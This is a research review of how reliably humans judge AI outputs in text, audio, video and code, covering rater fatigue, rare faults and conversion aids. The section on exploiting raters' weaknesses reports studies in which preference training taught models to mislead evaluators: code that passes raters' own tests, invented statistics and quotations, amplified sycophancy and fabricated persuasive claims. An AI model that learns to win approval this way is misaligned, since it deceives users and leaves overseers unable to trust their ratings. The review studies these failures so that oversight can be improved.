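Researchers could plant brief faults near the beginning, middle or end of two-minute videos. One group would watch each video without a break and then say whether it contained a fault. A second group would watch the same videos in segments and answer after each segment. A third would watch without a break, press a button whenever something seemed wrong, and also answer at the end.

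If the third group pressed the button for early faults but didn't report them at the end, the cause would be forgetting. If they rarely pressed it for early faults that people who saw segments caught, watching without a break would have made those faults harder to notice. If all three groups told faulty videos from faultless ones equally well, long videos would be no harder to judge than their parts.

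The flawless copies are essential because people who judge segments have more chances to raise a false alarm. If a viewer wrongly flags 2% of flawless segments, she will flag at least one segment in 22% of flawless twelve-segment videos. So the researchers should compare sensitivity (d') for whole videos, not just the number of faults caught. Some faults should also span two segments, such as a jacket that is blue in the first minute and green in the second. People who judge each segment separately may do worse on those, even if they catch more of the brief faults.

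## Whether raters tire faster in some media

A rater may judge her hundredth output of the day less well than her first. If people tire faster when they listen or watch than when they read, the differences between media will grow as the day goes on, and short experiments will miss that growth. But "fatigue" can mean four different changes, and a rater may show one without the others.

| Change | Measure that shows it | Consequence |
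|---|---|---|
| Falling sensitivity | d' for outputs known to be flawed or sound, early and late in the session | The rater is worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones |
| A shift in response bias | c for the same outputs | The rater flags less, or more, of everything |
| Less effort per output | Time, replays, or the number of places the rater looks at | Some flaws go unseen, unless practice has simply made the rater quicker |
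| Discomfort | Ratings of tiredness or difficulty, while d' and c stay level | Accuracy doesn't change, though the rater may quit |

Suppose a rater starts by flagging 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones, so that d' is about 2 and c is zero. An hour later, she flags only 69% of the flawed outputs. If she also flags 31% of the sound ones, d' has halved. If she flags only 7% of them, d' is still about 2, but c has risen to 0.5. She misses the same share of flaws in both cases, so we need her false-alarm rate to tell whether she has become less able to distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones or more reluctant to flag outputs.

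### The vigilance decrement

In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare times it jumped two positions instead of one. After half an hour they missed more of the jumps. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. According to Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review, *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break and feedback each reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

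Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such observers become worse at telling signals from other events or just more reluctant to report them. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested both possibilities by having people listen for 45 minutes to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to notice when a burst of noise contained a tone, and others when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, so all of them became more reluctant to respond. Only the group that had to remember the usual loudness at the faster pace became worse at telling signals from other sounds.

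This result suggests that listeners who must compare sounds from memory will tire sooner. Later evidence is less clear. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell, whether or not the task put a load on memory. The drop was 0.65 for tasks with a memory load and 0.63 for tasks without one, in units of the chance variation in scores, when the averages that Klein and Feltmate reprint are weighted by the number of conditions. Memory load did seem to matter when simple physical signals came at a fast pace.

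*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 adults on two tasks with pairs of lines, matched for difficulty, only one of which required memory. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter of the trials to 89% afterwards, with no reliable difference between the tasks. People made more false alarms in the task that did not require memory, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

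Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Thomson and colleagues, whose argument Klein and Feltmate describe, point out that people in these tasks make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. Suppose an observer's true d' stays at 4 while c rises from 1 to 1.5. Her hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and her false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. With only 100 non-signals, an experimenter will probably count no false alarms either time and replace the zero with the usual adjusted value of 0.5%. The calculated d' then falls from 3.6 to 3.1, although she can tell signals from non-signals as well as before. Lapses of attention, when an observer responds to nothing, can distort the figures in a similar way. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity.

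There is little evidence that how fast raters tire depends much on which sense they use. Parasuraman concluded from the studies available to him that the sense was unimportant. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* reports a small experiment in which people judged how long sounds and images lasted. Accuracy changed over time by about the same amount for both, but response times changed by different amounts.

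Whether the signal disappears seems to matter more. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the evidence then available that detection does not decline when signals stay in place until the observer responds. This puts recordings at a disadvantage, because a listener whose mind wanders for three seconds misses whatever played in that time, while a reader can find the sentence again if she realises that she has stopped reading.

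Vigilance tasks also present items much faster than most rating tasks do. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large fall in sensitivity within 18 minutes, but participants had to respond to 50 items a minute. Someone comparing chatbot answers sees a new pair every minute or two.

### People doing their real jobs

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four that measured it in people doing their ordinary work. Two were on radar, one on airport baggage and one on mammograms. None tested people who listen to recordings, read text or review code.

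Radar is the closest of these to video surveillance, because a signal may pass while the operator is looking elsewhere. A brief wartime report found that operators detected fewer signals after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 operators found no decline. In an airport study, one group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes and another for up to an hour, with breaks when they chose. Both groups caught similar shares of the simulated threats, but performance fell over time when the bags arrived quickly.

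The best evidence comes from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' study of 360 experts, who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The share of cancers they found did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them about two hours.

But the experts did change how they worked. They recommended further tests for 4.7% of women at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th woman, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The average time they spent on each woman's images fell from 74 seconds to 55. Pairs of experts who read the same batches in opposite orders showed the same trend, so it wasn't caused by easier cases coming last. The experts' response bias shifted and they put less effort into each case, but they still detected cancer about as well. The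 researchers suggest that the experts began by flagging even very weak signs, so they missed few additional cancers when they became stricter.

Other radiologists may have less room to become stricter. In a similar Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, the rate of cancers found fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. A crowd worker checking images for extra fingers may be less careful in the second hour than these radiologists, who are trained specialists and know that a missed cancer may kill someone.

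### When faults are rare

A rater who starts out expecting many faults may also flag fewer over time because she learns that there are few to find. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 vigilance studies in which people seemed to expect too many signals at first and then lowered their response rate towards the true signal rate.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original laboratory experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

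Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

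Now suppose that 1,000 AI outputs contain 10 faults, and that raters make errors at the rates found in this experiment.

| | Error rates from the clinic (1% with cancer) | Error rates from the test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed, out of 10 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance that at least one fault gets through | 97% | 72% |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 198 (20%) | 267 (27%) |

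The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, and the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Still, a developer who tests raters on a set where half the outputs are faulty may expect them to miss one fault in ten when they will miss three in ten. Experiments that plant errors in half the outputs have the same weakness.

The rarity of targets mainly affects response bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, bias shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. People may also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that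 searchers then look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Raters of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on categories with vague boundaries, in which people without feedback did the opposite and widened the category as examples became rare. For example, a rater looking for abusive messages might start to flag rude ones once the abusive ones had nearly disappeared.

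Researchers have found the effect with moving displays as well as still images, and in one experiment where people watched for road hazards, though only with feedback. Caruso and colleagues also cite early vigilance experiments in which rarity shifted bias for both sounds and sights. Their own analysis covers only visual search, so it doesn't show how much rarity affects people who check a written argument or a narrator's speech for mistakes.

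### Steady scores over 45 minutes of listening

The ITU limits listening sessions to 20 or 30 minutes, yet Broukhim and colleagues' listeners judged 20 pairs of answers at 136 seconds each, about 45 minutes in all, and their average scores did not drift. These need not conflict, because the ITU's limit protects people's ability to hear very small flaws in sound, while the listeners in this study rated how good the answers were. Nobody measured whether they noticed particular faults.

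Scores can stay steady even when raters start to notice far fewer flaws. Suppose a tenth of the answers contain a serious flaw, and a listener gives 40 to answers with a flaw she notices and 80 to the rest. If she notices every flaw, her average score is 76. If she later notices only half of them, her average rises to 78. Broukhim and colleagues' estimate of drift among listeners was very close to zero, but its margin of error allows a change of about 3.5 points in either direction between the first pair and the last (assuming they measured trial number in standard deviations, as in their analysis of speed). A 2-point rise is within that margin, so listeners could have started to miss half of the flaws without the researchers being able to tell.

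Working speed is more informative. The researchers' estimates imply that listeners took about 26% less time on the last pair than on the first, and readers about 43% less. Practice may explain this, but readers were also freer to rush, since listeners had to play every clip in full. A developer can see from the timings when a reader starts to skim, but not when a listener stops paying attention while a clip plays.

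Listeners and readers found the task about equally difficult, suggesting that listening caused little extra discomfort. This is weak evidence about effort, because the students in White and colleagues' study showed signs of a heavier load without reporting one. There is also slight evidence that more listening makes some people give up. In a follow-up, just over 20 new listeners heard the earlier conversation in a single voice instead of reading it, and the reliability of one rater's score fell from about 0.3 to 0.03. The researchers traced this drop to a subgroup of listeners who barely distinguished between the answers.

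Broukhim and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how time on task affects people who compare AI outputs. The experiments with video and code can't isolate this effect, because Lin and colleagues did not vary their raters' workload, and Baum and colleagues' developers all reviewed the smallest change first. None of these studies can show in which medium raters tire fastest.

### Choosing not to look

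Some raters stop checking because they decide it isn't worth the trouble. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment with coding agents. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well so far. One described watching YouTube while an agent wrote code. Another knew they weren't checking properly and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

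Some of this was unintentional. One person said that when busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking about the output. Others noticed only after something had gone wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. Interviews with 12 people also can't show how common either pattern is.

In the experiment that followed, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that gap is repair time, so it doesn't prove that longer checks would have found more defects. One participant said afterwards that the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth more effort.

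Exhaustion is a poor explanation for these failures, because people fixed more hidden defects in the second half of the session, after they had learned how their earlier programs performed. Measures of heart rate and breathing did not reliably differ between the defects people fixed and those they left in.

Checking less can be sensible for the reviewer. If one change in a hundred has a hidden defect, and a proper check takes five minutes longer than a glance, a reviewer spends more than eight extra hours for each defect present. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*, who approved more and commented less as they gained experience, may have made a similar calculation. A rest break would not change that calculation, but more serious consequences for missing a defect, or a quicker way to check, might.

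## Whether outputs can be shaped to exploit raters' weaknesses

A rater who misses a flaw lets one bad output through. If a developer then trains a system on her approvals, her mistake can affect thousands of later outputs. The harm depends on whether different raters make the same mistakes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a rater's score for an output is the sum of three parts:

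score = q + b + noise

Here q is the output's true quality, and b is its *appeal*, meaning anything that raises every rater's score without improving the output, such as a confident tone. The noise is error that differs from rater to rater. Assume the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for appeal and 4 for noise.

When one output scores a point higher than another, each part contributes, on average, its share of the total variance. With one rater the total is 5.5:

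quality: 1 / 5.5 = 0.18

appeal: 0.5 / 5.5 = 0.09

Noise makes up the other 0.73. Averaging nine raters' scores divides the variance of the noise by nine, to 0.44, so the total falls to 1.94:

quality: 1 / 1.94 = 0.51

appeal: 0.5 / 1.94 = 0.26

The extra raters nearly triple both figures, so the ratio stays at two to one. Even a panel of thousands would reach at most 0.67 and 0.33. Similarly, when a reward model is fitted to a very large number of comparisons, individual raters' errors mostly cancel out, but the model learns whatever appeals to all the raters.

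Good agreement among raters does not protect against exploitation. In this example, one rater's reliability is 1.5 / 5.5, or 0.27, and nine raters together reach 0.77, which is between the figures for Broukhim and colleagues' readers and listeners. Both numbers would be the same if appeal had no effect on the ratings and quality had a variance of 1.5, so they cannot show whether raters are responding to appeal.

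Training on these scores would still improve the outputs, because quality varies more than appeal. The danger is greater when a system can't easily do better work but can easily make its work look better. If the variance of quality among its outputs is only 0.1, a one-point advantage with nine raters includes 0.10 points of quality and 0.48 points of appeal.

### How training amplifies a shared preference

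Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when raters share a preference for agreement. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the idealised form of preference training they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for the reply and β is how strongly training favours high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

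Suppose 30% of an untrained model's replies agree with a user's mistake, and each of these receives a reward 0.5 higher than any reply that corrects it. If β, the strength of the training, is 1, agreeing replies rise to 41% of the total. If β is 4, they rise to 76%, even though the raters' preference is the same.

For weak training, Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in any trait is roughly β times the covariance between that trait and the reward. If a model never agrees with the mistake, there is nothing to amplify. By the same formula, quality falls if replies that earn higher rewards tend to be worse. Strong training can favour a trait that scores badly on average if a few replies with that trait earn extremely high rewards.

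### What the medium can change

A medium can affect the size of the appeal, the size of the noise, or both. The table compares three imaginary media, each with nine raters and a quality variance of 1.

| Imaginary medium | Variance of appeal | Variance of one rater's noise | Quality in a one-point advantage | Appeal in a one-point advantage | Reliability of nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
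| Baseline | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| More appeal | 1 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| More noise | 0.5 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Raters agree most in the medium with more appeal, even though it misleads them most. Adding raters never brings that medium back to the baseline, whereas doubling the panel to 18 is enough for the noisy medium.

If listening made judgments less consistent, as the memory view suggests, spoken outputs would not necessarily be easier to exploit. That depends on whether listeners forget the same things or different things. If they all remember the ending best, a strong ending makes a recording more appealing, and training can favour strong endings.

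### Training on approval in text and code

The main experiment on this problem is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. The researchers had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers.

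In the text task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Three minutes is enough to read about 700 words at average speed.

In the code task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test in a much larger set, averaging 34 tests per problem. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

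The researchers trained the text model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of code to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They based this on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

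| | Text, reward model for this task | Text, general reward model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the reward model made for the text task, raters did worse than chance. The 90% figure for code represents nine out of ten people, and the result was only just statistically significant.

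Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. In the text task, they used their full three minutes both times. In the code task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Training changed the outputs in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before training, the text model often argued for a wrong answer with irrelevant quotations, or switched partway from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. Incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so raters relied more on their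 tests. In one case, raters recognized as incorrect a program that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but approved one that passed 26.8%.

Wen and colleagues also report that code raters' judgments correlated at 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness and at 0.63 with one another. If the raters' errors were independent, their judgments should have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They agreed far more than their accuracy could explain, so much of what they agreed on was wrong. If these figures include programs from the trained model, training may have produced part of the shared error.

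As a check, the researchers trained models on correctness itself, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not training as such.

### How far the text results hold up

The most serious objection concerns the training rather than the raters. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the experiment's code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before they reached the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. A model that couldn't find the right answer could raise its reward only by arguing better, which is the situation described above, where outputs vary in appeal but hardly in quality.

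Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. This suggests that the full text accounted for most of the improvement.

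The rerun is good evidence that the original experiment exaggerates what happens in well-run training. It doesn't show that raters wouldn't have been misled, because the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. It is therefore unknown whether raters would have accepted more or fewer of the remaining wrong answers. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, its wrong answers might still be more persuasive.

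The code result is less affected. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect in code. They also accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

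The original researchers reply on the same page that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters have no time to check a long article. The second point is stronger. Someone with ten minutes to judge an hour-long recording also has to do so without knowing most of what it contains. But the raters in this experiment had the passage and could check quotations against it, so the reward model had less information than they did.

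### Later experiments with text

No exact replication with people seems to have appeared, but two large studies from 2025 tested related forms of training. Both found a similar gap between what people liked or believed and what was true or useful.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shopping chatbot that could see product features its customers could not. They trained one version on customer satisfaction immediately after the conversation, and another on satisfaction after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model played the customer and supplied the ratings during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

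| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A value of −1 means the product lacked a feature the customer needed, 0 means no purchase, and 1 means the cheapest suitable product. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction claimed that two televisions had the resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. A developer who looked only at the first row of the table would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. More careful raters would not have helped much, because the customers could not check the claim before buying.

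In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on real people's reactions. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to change their minds. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train the reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

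Selecting replies this way moved opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale with open-weight models, and an average of 0.63 points with models that their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the extensively trained models' replies may have varied less, leaving less to choose between. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive, including instructions to fill the conversation with facts, also made their claims less accurate. Persuading people differs from winning their approval, but a rater who believes a false claim is likely to approve it.

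*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme result from training that rewarded only changing a listener's mind. With stubborn listeners, a model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The listeners appear to have been other models, so the figures are weak evidence of how many of these claims a person would believe.

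People can also mislead raters without any such training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz-takers whose human partners tried to deceive them had an accuracy of 62.4%, 7.8 percentage points lower than people who worked alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the human partners, whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones. Persuasiveness raises accuracy when the persuader is right, so it isn't harmful in itself, but a reward for persuasion alone doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

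### Images altered to sway a viewer

Slight changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog, while a person sees only faint noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes also affect people. They showed 38 people altered photographs for about 63 milliseconds each and asked which of two things each photograph contained.

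People made more mistakes with the altered photographs than with unaltered ones. In most cases, they also made more mistakes than when the same alteration was upside down, which spoils its effect on programs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the same experimental design and number of people, with an increase over the upside-down version of four to nine percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations. Elsayed and colleagues note that the alterations generally did not fool viewers who had no time limit.

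The 2023 experiments tested whether a weaker influence remains when people can look for as long as they like. About 390 people in each of three experiments saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same subject, so people could not use it to choose between them. They chose the version researchers had altered towards "cat" about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. With the smallest alteration, they did so 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for an image-recognition program. When people had to name what was in a single altered photograph, they made few errors.

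*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) casts doubt on experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed what label a program had given to a seemingly meaningless pattern. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the program more often than chance. But a participant counted as agreeing after matching the program on only two of 48 patterns, a threshold that about 45% of blindfolded people would also have met. On average, participants matched the program on about 10% of the patterns.

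The choice of possible answers also mattered. A program had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and people could easily pick that label when the alternatives were random. They did much worse when the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also look like a glowing orange curve. Over ten such patterns, people's agreement with the program fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

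Dujmović and colleagues did not overturn the 2018 result, which they call small but statistically significant. The 2023 experiments also avoid the problem with the answers, because in one of them participants chose differently between the same two pictures when the question named a different animal or object.

An influence of two percentage points is too weak to matter when one person judges one picture. But in 10,000 independent comparisons, chance would rarely move the result more than one percentage point from 50%, so a reward model could learn from a preference that none of the raters noticed. This is an inference from the size of the effect, as the researchers did not train anything on people's choices in these experiments. They designed the alterations to fool programs and did not test whether an alteration can make a flawed picture seem acceptable.

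### Voices, faces and visual polish

A pleasant voice or an attractive picture leads to misplaced approval only when it raises the score for some other quality, such as the accuracy of the words. When raters are judging how natural a voice sounds, its sound is part of what they are rating.

One of Groh and colleagues' experiments suggests that outputs can be shaped to exploit raters' weaknesses. Adding genuine footage to a voice shifted people's bias by 0.34 towards "authentic" but hardly changed their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell authentic from fake. A fact-checker who would otherwise miss 16% of flawed outputs would miss about 26% if a polished presentation shifted their bias by the same amount. Nobody has shown that this shift occurs in fact-checking, though photographs have made false claims more believable.

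In Parthasarathy and colleagues' study, raters' overall preferences for still images mostly followed attractiveness, so training on those preferences would reward a system more for making attractive images than correct ones.

The evidence that voices can mislead listeners is weaker. Broukhim and colleagues' main experiment used a single neutral voice, which could not favour either answer in a pair. Their follow-up shows only that a voice can change how listeners use the rating scale. To show that a voice misleads listeners, researchers would need to give a better voice to some of the wrong answers and see whether more listeners approved them.

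A system that controls its own presentation could come to exploit raters' weaknesses without anyone planning it. Suppose a model produces several narrated answers to each question, and raters slightly prefer a warm, unhurried voice. If that voice is equally common in right and wrong answers, training on their ratings makes it more common but does no other harm. If the model tends to sound hesitant when it is unsure, training removes the hesitation and raters lose a useful warning.

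None of these studies of sound and pictures trained a system on raters' scores and then counted the errors that people accepted. Cho and colleagues came closest by training a system on listeners' preferences, but their results don't show whether listeners became worse at noticing mistakes in the trained system's answers.

### Whether some media are easier to exploit

Wen and colleagues' results leave unclear whether text is easier to exploit than code. False acceptance rose by about 24 percentage points in text and 18 in code, but it started lower in code. Relative to its starting level, it rose more in code (62%) than in text (50% or 59%). The tasks also differed in their raters, time limits, models and rewards, and the flaws in the training affected the text results more.

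The altered photographs had much smaller effects, but the researchers deliberately kept the alterations slight. A system that learns from raters' approval can change anything in the picture, so these small effects don't show that images are safe. There is no comparable figure for audio or video.

Theory doesn't settle the order either. A video gives a system more to adjust than a transcript, including the speaker's face, voice and pacing, and each could add appeal. It also gives raters more places to notice that something is wrong. A reviewer can run a program, which should limit how much its appearance misleads her, but the model Wen and colleagues trained passed the tests that reviewers tended to write. A model rewarded for reviewers' approval might similarly learn to leave in delocalised defects, which reviewers often miss.

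The existing evidence therefore supports the claim that, for text and code, training can raise approval without improving the work when the reward depends on checks too weak to tell good outputs from bad ones. The size of this effect in current systems is uncertain, because Wen and colleagues' models date from 2023 and had only about seven billion parameters. The evidence does not support ranking media by how easily a system can exploit their raters.

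To compare text and speech fairly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions with known answers, using readers' approvals for one copy and listeners' approvals for the other. New readers and new listeners would then judge both copies. If the copy trained on listeners' approvals misled listeners but not readers, it would have learned to exploit something specific to sound. If it misled both groups equally, the weakness would lie in what people know or bother to check, not in the medium.

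## Whether converting an output or adding AI help removes the differences

If a medium makes outputs hard to check, a developer can use software to transcribe a recording, describe a video or summarise a long report, and the rater then reads the result. The developer can also leave the output as it is and give the rater an AI assistant. Either way, the rater relies partly on the output of a second system, which makes its own mistakes.

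### What each conversion keeps and loses

| Conversion | What the rater gains | What disappears | A fault it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Can search every word and compare distant passages | Tone, emphasis, pauses, sound quality | A warning in a joking voice |
| Describing a video in words | Can search whatever the description mentions | Whatever it leaves out, and most of the movement | A wire that touches the wrong terminal for a second |
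| Summarising a long text | Can read the main claims in minutes | Details, qualifications, contradictions between chapters | "May help some patients" shortened to "helps patients" |
| Showing selected moments | Sees or hears the original, but less of it | Everything in between, including slow changes | A jacket that is blue early on and green later |

An hour of speech at audiobook pace contains 8,400 to 10,800 words, which take 35 to 45 minutes to read at the average rate, so a transcript saves a rater only 15 to 25 minutes. The larger gain is that a rater can search for an earlier statement, such as a drug's dose, instead of having to remember it. But a transcript leaves out the voice, which is sometimes the evidence a rater needs. Groh and colleagues' participants recognised fewer fake speeches from transcripts than from audio.

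A full description of a video can take longer to read than the video takes to watch. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed descriptions of about 4,000 clips. The average clip lasted about six seconds, and its description had about 405 words, which would take about 102 seconds to read. At that density, a ten-minute video would need about 40,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading. A description short enough to save time has to omit most of the detail, and its writer decides what to omit.

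That writer may also be weakest at describing what distinguishes a video from a photograph. Cen and colleagues found that existing models described people and scenes well but struggled with motion and camera movement. In one older dataset, GPT-4V wrote descriptions from stills taken every two seconds, and it sometimes called a moving shot static. If a hand passed through a table for half a second, stills that far apart would capture it only a quarter of the time. People make similar mistakes. One untrained crowd worker described an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its straight lines.

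### A correct answer in a misleading tone

Suppose a caller asks a voice assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. It replies, "It can raise your blood pressure, so ask a pharmacist first." The words are correct, but the voice laughs through the warning and rushes the advice as if it were a formality, and the caller takes the ibuprofen.

If an answer's only fault is outside its words, a rater who reads the transcript will approve it. More time, more raters or a more accurate transcript won't help.

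Software could add labels such as "amused" or "hurried" to the transcript. These would alert the rater only if the software recognised the tone, and they wouldn't tell her whether a listener would ignore the warning. She could instead hear just the four seconds that contain the warning. This keeps the tone, but somebody has to know which four seconds matter. Without the rest of the answer, she also can't tell whether the voice laughs at everything, in which case callers might give the laugh less attention.

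Using both the transcript and the audio solves much of the problem. The rater reads the transcript to check the facts, marks each warning or instruction, and listens to the marked passages. For a 150-word answer with one four-second warning, this takes about 42 seconds, while hearing the whole answer takes 50 to 64 seconds. The rater would still miss a misleading tone in a passage that looked harmless on the page.

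### Splitting a long output into parts

*Decomposition* divides a task that is too long for a person to check into parts that a person can check. OpenAI applied it to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, about seven hours of reading, but to judge a single step, a rater only had to compare a short summary with the text it came from.

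Few of the finished summaries were good. People who had read the books gave them 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time, and 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people, about 5% of the time. Current models write far better summaries, but better writing doesn't solve the problem that a detail can look trivial in its own passage and turn out to matter 300 pages later. A rater who sees only the first chapter can reasonably approve a summary that leaves out a gun on the wall. Losses also build up from round to round. If each round of summarising keeps an important detail 90% of the time, three rounds keep it 73% of the time.

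The same problem arises when raters score a video in segments, or check a text sentence by sentence and so can't notice that a warning is missing. Splitting an output into parts makes local defects easier to find, but it makes defects that aren't visible in any single part harder to find unless someone is assigned to compare the parts.

### Showing raters only the moments that matter

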